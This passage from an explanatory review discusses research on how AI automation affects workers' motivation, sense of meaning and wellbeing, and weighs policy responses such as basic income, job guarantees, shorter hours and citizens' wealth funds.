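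These studies don't settle how the AI tools of the past few years affect the people who use them. They show no sign of large harm to people who keep their jobs, and the drops in life satisfaction they find are much smaller than the drop from unemployment.

### Motivation after help from AI

Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers decide who uses AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did short tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it, while others did both alone. AI improved performance on the task where people used it. But Fortune (2025) reported that when they then worked alone, their motivation to do the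 task for its own sake fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

One explanation is that AI takes over the part of the task that people find absorbing. Another is that people find a task more tedious without AI when they have just had its help on a previous one. In that case the loss would matter mainly for people who switch between working with and without AI, and might disappear for someone who always uses it. The experiments lasted minutes and involved tasks set by strangers, so they can't show whether people's feelings about their own jobs change over months.

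*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test with professional illustrators. With AI, the illustrators produced a decent picture much sooner, but further effort improved it less than it would have without AI, so many stopped early and accepted a worse final picture. That is a sensible response, and they may have been glad of the free time. But Gheaus and Herzog count excellence among the goods that work offers, and people who stop at "good enough" will have fewer chances to achieve it.

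### Which tasks AI can take

Industrial robots mostly took over heavy and dangerous work, and workers had fewer injuries as a result. AI may take over more of the work that people enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 202 American workers rated 171 computer tasks from their own occupations on 33 statements and questions, such as how free they were to decide how to do the task. These appear to be the same ratings that Ghia and colleagues used to study pointless tasks. Ranjit and Zhou's team then had the language model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They compared tasks that AI could probably do or greatly speed up with tasks that it probably couldn't.

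The two kinds of task differed on seven of the 33 items. Tasks exposed to AI, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student through personal problems, scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection.

The evidence for this is limited. Ranjit and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale. That is a small difference, though the gaps were often larger within particular sectors. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, but the one for creativity did not. So the finding that AI threatens the creative parts of jobs depends on a language model's predictions of what workers would say, while the findings about freedom and happiness have some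 support from workers themselves. The measure of exposure comes from AI patents, which show what the technology could do rather than how employers use it.

Combined with the results of Ghia and colleagues, these ratings suggest that workers most want to hand over the tasks they find pointless, but that AI is not especially suited to those tasks. How AI affects a worker's day then depends partly on how the employer organises the work. Ranjit and colleagues describe a product designer whose software generates the page layouts, leaving the designer to tidy them up. They suggest letting the designer sketch first and using AI for the mechanical steps that follow.

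### A machine that makes work feel less worthwhile

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans proposes that AI could harm workers even if nobody used it. In his account, besides pay, workers care about whether their job produces something useful and whether their own effort makes a difference to the result. A machine that could do the task leaves the usefulness unchanged but makes the worker's effort matter less, because the result no longer depends on that person.

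A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. A proofreader minds the effort of a day's work as much as losing 90 dollars, but the usefulness of the work is worth 10 to her and making a difference is worth 20. The lowest pay she will accept is

lowest pay = effort − usefulness − making a difference = 90 − 10 − 20 = 60

Her work is worth 100 a day to her employer.

1. An inventor builds a machine that does the proofreading at a running cost of 70 a day. The employer has no reason to use it, because the proofreader costs only 60.
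2. She now knows that the machine could do her work. The texts are as useful as before, but she no longer feels that they depend on her, so the 20 disappears and she wants 80 a day.
3. The machine is now cheaper than she is, so the employer replaces her.
4. The inventor can charge the employer up to 80 a day, which leaves a profit of 10. If the proofreader had still been willing to work for 60, the inventor could not have covered the running cost.

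Before the invention, the day's work created 100 − 90 + 10 + 20 = 40 dollars of value, shared between employer and worker. Afterwards it creates 100 − 70 = 30 dollars. The inventor makes money even though people are worse off overall, because part of the profit comes from the meaning the machine removed from the proofreader's job.

Wages don't always adjust as they do in the second step. If the proofreader had a contract at $65 a day, she was earning $5 more than she needed to stay, so she would bear $5 of the $20 loss herself before leaving became worthwhile. The loss also occurs at employers that never buy the machine, but the inventor has no reason to take that loss into account. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans added that a developer might profit by demonstrating a machine in public before selling it, because the publicity alone makes human work seem less worthwhile.

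Gans did not test this theoretical model on data. It depends on how much people care about being needed, rather than just useful. Someone who bakes for a family dinner may enjoy it even knowing that a shop could supply the cake, while a translator who spent years learning a language may mind a great deal about no longer being needed.

Jacobs's survey offers a weak test of Gans's argument. If Gans is right, workers who think AI could replace them should value their jobs less and accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave. The fall should be largest in the intrinsic group, who care about making a difference, and close to zero in the pay group, who work for the money. For each standard deviation increase in how likely workers thought it was that AI would replace them, the income they would accept fell by 3.4 percentage points of pay in the intrinsic group and 2.1 points in the pay group. The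 intrinsic group's answers fell more, as predicted, but the pay group's fell too, probably because people who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to take a guaranteed income while it is on offer. The community group's answers fell most, by 4.0 points, which Gans's argument doesn't predict, since AI that can do the work doesn't remove the colleagues.

A better test would follow workers in one trade whose employers did not buy a capable new machine, from before it appeared until after everyone had heard of it. If Gans is right, these workers should come to find their jobs less meaningful, and their employers should have to pay more to fill those jobs.

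## What the evidence implies for economies with much less human work

In Gans's model, a proofreader's job loses part of its value before any machine takes it. Inferring what would happen if machines took most jobs is harder, because that has not happened in any rich country. The review by Chan and colleagues is the fullest attempt. It matches groups who already live without ordinary jobs to possible futures with AI.

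### Chan and colleagues' argument

The four researchers chose studies by judgement, not by a fixed search procedure, and favoured those that followed people over time or used natural experiments. They trace the differences between the groups to choice, other sources of the latent benefits of work, and social norms and safety nets, and they draw four lessons for governments:

- Let people choose whether to leave work, and protect their ability to choose again later.
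- Provide other sources of the latent benefits, such as volunteering, civic roles or public jobs.
- Expect the norm to work to persist in the short term, and wherever AI displaces only some people.
- Help people quickly, because the harm of losing a job begins at once.

They also conclude that purely material measures such as a basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". They argue that money doesn't replace the latent benefits of work, can leave people dependent on whoever pays it, and doesn't change what others expect of them.

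This conclusion is less secure than the four lessons, partly because Chan and colleagues left out the basic-income trials. They did so because most participants were working and still needed to, and because the trials already get plenty of attention in debates about AI. But the first reason would also exclude some of the lottery winners they rely on. The average Swedish prize was worth about $13,000 a year over 30 years, and recipients in the German cash trial got €14,400 a year, so neither group could comfortably stop working for good.

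The payment trials do not establish how people would fare with much less work. The German payments raised people's sense of purpose, but nearly all the recipients kept their jobs, and the larger American trial found no lasting gain in wellbeing.

The pension-age studies are a stronger challenge. Unemployed men in Europe became much less depressed on reaching pension age, though they gained no job and little income. If joblessness hurts mainly because people expect men below pension age to work, a basic income might be enough wherever that expectation is weak. Chan and colleagues accept this, so their description of a basic income as "highly insufficient" fits today's societies better than one in which few people work.

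Chan and colleagues' emphasis on choice has a similar weakness. They are especially confident about it because studies of retirees and of mothers agree. But unhappiness may affect how both groups describe their choices, so the agreement could reflect a shared bias. Kasy and Lehner, in their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, also argue that a basic income gives people more autonomy. The emphasis on choice is therefore partly an argument for basic income, which Chan and colleagues consider insufficient.

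The table shows which groups they match with each future, and which other evidence comes close.

| Future | Group in the review | Other close evidence | Main difference from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven displacement | The unemployed | Factory closures, robot studies | AI may remove an occupation for good |
| Shared abundance | Lottery winners, retirees | Pension-age studies, cash trials | Most adults of working age still had jobs |
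| Guaranteed jobs | Gulf citizens | Marienthal, the camp trials | People still needed much of the work done |
| Much shorter hours | None | One-day jobs in Britain, four-day weeks | Most other people worked full time |
| Dependence | Spouses without an income, Gulf citizens | Hereditary elites | Many could still find a job if they had to |

### Uneven displacement

This future most resembles the present, so the evidence about it is strongest. Newly unemployed German men rated their lives about one point lower than men with jobs, and they hardly adapted. In Denmark, plant closures led to 3.6 extra deaths per 1,000 men within four years. If AI displaced a million men and the Danish rate applied, about 3,600 more would die in that time. Some people who kept their jobs would probably be worse off too, because they would fear losing them.

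These figures could be too low. Most of the recovery in workers' mental health comes when they find another job, and Chan and colleagues point out that AI may eliminate whole occupations instead of suspending them for a recession. A typical Danish worker could look for similar work at another firm, while a translator might find that no firm hires translators. But a government that had become much richer through AI could pay displaced workers more, and for longer, than any country in these studies did.

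*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, by the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026), argues that the hard period is this transition, not the world after work. Scripter accepts the point, made by writers such as Danaher and Susskind, that people can find meaning outside paid work. But Scripter thinks this offers little comfort to people who lose their jobs while most others keep theirs, for two reasons. First, their society still treats a job as proof of being a respectable adult. Second, people build their identities over decades around particular projects. A long-haul driver who loses their job to self-driving lorries may know that gardening is worthwhile and still be unable to care about it as they cared about driving. Scripter compares this loss to grief.

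Retirees offer a test of the second reason. They too give up work that has shaped their identity, yet the wellbeing of about 70% hardly changes. So losing a long-standing identity isn't enough to make most people unhappy. Scripter could reply that a displaced driver, unlike a retired one, has had a career cut short, and people forced to retire do fare worse. But the contrast between retired and displaced workers suggests that other people's expectations harm wellbeing more than the loss of identity does.

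Scripter's account also fits older workers better than the people AI seems to have affected first. The signs of harm so far are mainly in the hiring of young people, who have no long career to grieve for. Their losses may still be large. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that unemployment does the worst lasting psychological harm to people who experience it when young.

### Shared abundance

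Studies of lottery winners and retirees suggest that most people would be content with a secure income and no need to work, and that many would work anyway. But neither group closely resembles people in an economy with much less human work, because most of the winners kept their jobs and the retirees had already had careers.

The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Megan Juelfs have worked out who should stop working first in such a future. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing. In a simplified version of their model, a person's wellbeing is

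U = u(c) + v(1 − h) + x(αh)

Here c is what the person consumes, h is the share of time they spend working, and α is the strength of the benefits of work besides pay, such as company and purpose. The functions u, v and x turn consumption, free time and these benefits, respectively, into wellbeing. As machines produce more, an hour of human work adds less to anyone's consumption. The planner therefore phases out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least.

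Some people should keep working even if they are not paid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with all their time free would lose 1 point of wellbeing by giving up an hour of it. A nurse who gains 3 points from the company and purpose of an hour on the ward should work that hour without pay, while a warehouse worker who gains 0.5 points should not. This conclusion assumes that α stays the same when a machine can do the job just as well, but Gans's model implies that it would fall.

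Jacobs's survey gives a rough idea of how many people resemble the nurse. About a quarter of workers said they would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income equal to their full pay. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, such people should keep working however rich society becomes. The true share could be higher, since many of those who would leave planned to look for other work, or lower, since the workers live in a society where people without jobs lose respect.

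The order in which people stop work matters more than it does in the model. If the least productive workers stopped first, they would live on benefits among neighbours who still had jobs. The money would make this better than today's unemployment, but the norm theory predicts that they would still feel they had failed. Korinek and Juelfs note that people who work hard to gain status lower the status of others. If having a job has the same effect on people without one, a government should be wary of encouraging those with jobs to keep working. Shortening everyone's hours together would avoid singling anyone out, but output would fall more at first because the most productive people would also work less.

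### Whether the norm to work would fade

Forecasts of wellbeing under shared abundance depend mainly on whether the norm that people should work would last. If it did, millions of people with comfortable incomes might still feel like failures, but if it faded, their lives might come to resemble retirement.

Findings on local joblessness suggest that the norm of working could fade, since being out of work hurt British and German men less when more people around them were jobless too. Among unemployed European men who reached pension age, distress kept falling for five years as more of their peers retired. But most adults had jobs in all the regions Clark studied, so those data can't show whether the norm would weaken steadily as more people stopped working, or hold until most people broke it and then collapse.

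In Denmark, losing a job raised deaths more where local unemployment was high, which seems to conflict with the idea that joblessness does less harm where it is more normal. But high unemployment also makes another job harder to find. If everyone had a secure income, nobody would need another job to pay the rent, so most of that harm should disappear. On this reading, the Danish results are more a reason to worry about uneven displacement than about shared abundance.

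Deaths rose even though Denmark already supported unemployed people generously, which weakens this explanation. The men may have worried because their benefits would run out, or they may have suffered because they wanted to work and saw little chance of it. A basic income would not remove the second cause. The Danish registers don't record what the men wanted, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

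People can get status from things other than jobs, even in a society where most adults work. Clara Collier's Asterisk essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes the sociologist Herbert Gans's study of Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the late 1950s. The men had insecure manual jobs, thought little about them, and earned respect as good talkers in a close circle of relatives and friends. They bullied boys who wanted office careers. This shows that a group can care little about occupations while the rest of the city still cares. But the men worked to support their families, so the study doesn't show that joblessness would carry no shame.

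How fast such a change could happen is uncertain. Some husbands in the Rohingya camps came to accept their wives' working within weeks, but five years of mass joblessness did not remove the expectation that men should earn. Unemployed Europeans felt better within a year of reaching pension age, probably because they could then call themselves "retired", which was already a respected status. People under pension age have no equivalent. Scripter thinks that people who have never known work may not feel its loss, so most of the harm would fall on generations who grew up expecting a career.

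Governments might shorten the wait by extending retirement, a respected status that already exists, to younger people. If AI took over more work, they could lower the pension age in steps, so that each year's new pensioners joined a large group who were already content. This would suit a 58-year-old with a long career better than a 25-year-old, since people tend to see retirement as a reward for past work. Kasy and Lehner argue that payments to everyone carry no stigma, because receiving one doesn't signal failure. Such payments would remove the shame of claiming benefits, but people without jobs might still feel ashamed, because neighbours could see who went out to work.

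### Whether unpaid activity can replace jobs

In studies of volunteering, retirees who volunteer report better lives, but refugees who did unpaid surveying in the 2023 camp trial had no measurable gain in wellbeing. Part of the difference is probably that people who are already doing well are more likely to volunteer. The refugees also had not chosen their task.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups lacked different things. Retirees already have an income and a respected place in society, so volunteering adds company and purpose. Refugee men had lost their standing as providers, and unpaid work could not restore it. If so, unpaid activity could work well under shared abundance, but only once people without jobs were respected. It would do much less for a 35-year-old whose friends all still had jobs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

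Collier gives an example of unpaid activity filling people's lives. In a 1984 study by Susan Ostrander, upper-class women in a Midwestern American city raised money for hospitals, operas and charities. Almost none had a paid job. They had schedules, colleagues and duties, and about a third disliked the work but felt obliged to do it. So obligation, which Jahoda thought only employment could provide to most people, doesn't always require a wage. But one woman said she got her satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful", and the women's standing came from belonging to an exclusive class, which can't include everybody.

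*Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* argues that people could in principle find every benefit of work elsewhere except contributing to society. The paper counts unpaid work as work, so a volunteer who drives patients to hospital contributes as much as a paid driver. The volunteer would contribute less if the patients preferred a driverless car. If AI replaced only paid work, volunteering could become more important, but if it also did most of the caring and organising, people would lose much of their reason to volunteer.

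In *Deep Utopia* (2024), according to Scripter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be left for people if machines removed the need for many other activities as well as jobs. Bostrom also suggests that joblessness might not be harmful in a world where nobody had worked for a long time, and that new desires, ambitious projects or competition for status could keep people working indefinitely. There is little evidence today about such a world. The closest findings are that people enjoy sport, music and friends more than work, though none of these needs to be useful, and that people experience more flow at work when more is at stake.

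Susskind thinks governments will have to help people use their free time. In an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *A World Without Work*, he calls for leisure policies to complement labour-market policies, and points out that Britain already has a government department that keeps major museums free and makes sure children can learn to swim and ride a bicycle. The time diaries give this idea some support. Unemployed Germans watched about an hour more television a day than people with jobs, and people in another study were happier and more absorbed in creative hobbies than in front of a screen. But no trial has shown that free classes or clubs improve the lives of people without jobs, who may lack company or confidence more than opportunities.

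### Guaranteed jobs and payments with conditions

The job guarantee in Marienthal and the camp trials suggest that guaranteed jobs would help people who want work and can't find it. They are weaker evidence about people who have other things to do. Participants in Marienthal also did work the town needed, caring for elderly residents and public gardens. If machines could do all this better, a guaranteed job might feel like the pretence that Graeber described.

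Korinek and Juelfs offer a way to decide when the state should subsidise jobs that the market would not. In words, their formula is

subsidy per hour = value of the work to other people, beyond what it produces + value to the worker that the worker overlooks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour in a workplace gives colleagues company worth $2, and that the worker underestimates its benefit to her own wellbeing by $3. The right subsidy is $5 an hour. If she knows how good the job is for her, the right subsidy falls to $2, because she already takes that benefit into account.

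Jahoda's theory implies that many people overlook the benefits of a timetable. The camp trials show little sign of this among people who had tried the job, since most employees in the first trial were willing to keep working without pay. People who have been out of work for years may still underestimate these benefits, which is a reason to offer them a trial period rather than a permanent subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs themselves prefer an unconditional income once wages fall far enough. They conjecture that society would eventually find better ways than jobs to provide friendship and political stability.

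Susskind proposes something between a guaranteed job and a basic income. He worries that people will resent those who receive public money without contributing, so he would make a basic income conditional on activities that the community values. He notes that about 15 million people in Britain already volunteer regularly, about half the number who do paid work.

The 2023 camp trial is the closest test of this proposal, although the team did not design it as one. Men gained more from money they had to work for than from the same money with no conditions, while for women the difference could easily be due to chance. These results give Susskind's idea modest support. But the refugees thought of the money as a wage, whereas recipients of a conditional income might see the task as a requirement for getting benefits. Officials would also have to decide who had done enough, and could stop paying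 those who had not. Fryer's theory predicts that the resulting insecurity would do harm.

Susskind also argues that governments could not stay neutral about what makes a good life, though liberal philosophers often want them to. A job guarantee favours work, while a basic income treats leisure as equally good. A government could offer both, as Kasy and Lehner suggest and Chan and colleagues' "portfolio of options" would allow. People could then choose, but the government would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

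### Much shorter hours

The economist David Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, follows Marx and the designer William Morris in arguing that technology should make work both shorter and more rewarding, and that this requires workers to have more control over it, including through ownership. He criticises defenders of full-time work such as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who oppose a basic income and want technology to preserve good jobs, for overlooking how much workers would gain from more free time. He also criticises "post-work" writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who hope to abolish work through full automation, for assuming that work can't be made better.

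There is separate evidence for each part of the proposal. British people gained much of the mental-health benefit of employment from a job of up to eight hours a week. Employees on four-day weeks felt better. Australians who moved from unemployment into poor jobs did worse than those who stayed unemployed. Shorter hours would also keep the norm that people should work from dividing them, because everyone would still have a job.

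But the four-day-week trials only reduced hours to about 30 a week, and nobody knows whether a one-day-a-week job would still give people an occupation to be proud of if everyone had one. People might see it as just another chore, or they might value it more because the rest of their week was free.

The idea of sharing out working hours also depends on human work keeping some economic value. Korinek and Juelfs point out that nobody can earn more for a task than it costs to have a machine do it. If that cost fell below what a person needs to live on, wages would be too low to support anyone, however the hours were shared. Short hours could still be good for people, but most of their income would have to come from something other than work.

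### Dependence

The evidence on married women without an income and on Gulf citizens suggests that people who depend on others for money can be satisfied while it comes but vulnerable if it stops. Savings would not protect most people. Korinek and Juelfs report that the median American family's wealth covers only about two years of its income.

Collier's account of the French and Russian courts in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries shows another problem. The aristocrats were rich and did no paid work, but their position depended on the favour of someone more powerful. Their memoirs describe days of gossip, quarrels over precedence and constant attention to who was rising or falling. Collier chose vivid cases, and memoir writers are not a random sample, so the account can't show how common such lives were. The comparison also fails if everyone has a legal right to the same payment, because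 nobody gains by flattering an official. It would fit better if a company or a ministry decided individual cases.

This is a reason to be cautious about conditional payments and to give people assets instead of allowances. Susskind proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund, through which the state would own valuable capital on its citizens' behalf, somewhat as Norway and Alaska do. People could still lose out if a government raided the fund, but the government would not have to raise new taxes from the owners of AI every year. In the German cash trial, a substantial share of the gains in wellbeing outlasted the payments, possibly because recipients had saved some of the money.

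People without jobs would also lose a source of political power, because they could no longer strike. The West Enders had warm friendships but no unions or clubs of their own, and they failed to stop the city from demolishing their neighbourhood. Such losses would not appear in life satisfaction surveys until something went wrong, so a society could score well for years while its people became less able to defend their position.

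### Studies that would settle most

The most useful trial would compare a secure income, the same income with a job, and the same income with an unpaid activity that people chose themselves. It would need to last for years and include a comparison group that received none of these. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups is roughly

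n = 15.7 / d²

This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. To find a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, each group needs about 1,570 people. Paying that many people €1,200 a month for three years would cost about €68 million per group, or about €200 million for the three paid groups. This is several times what the American trial paid out. Comparing people with their own earlier answers, as the German team did, would reduce the number of people needed.

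Even that trial could not show whether norms fade, because most people outside it would still have jobs. Better evidence could come from places where mass unemployment has lasted for decades. Susskind mentions research on attitudes to work in South Africa, and Chan and colleagues note that they did not cover poorer countries with high unemployment and new kinds of welfare. Researchers could compare generations in such places to see whether people who grew up among jobless adults suffer less from being jobless themselves. They would have to separate the effects of norms from those of poverty, perhaps by studying regions that introduced cash payments at different times.

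Researchers could use redundancy pay to study, more cheaply, people who lose a job but keep their income. Some employers give much more redundancy pay to staff who have passed a certain length of service. Workers who lost their jobs to AI just before and just after reaching that threshold would be similar in most ways, except that those who had reached it could live for much longer without a wage. If both groups fared equally badly, lost income could not be the main cause of the harm. If the better-paid group did well, even among neighbours who still worked, the case for replacing people's income would be much stronger than Chan and colleagues allow.
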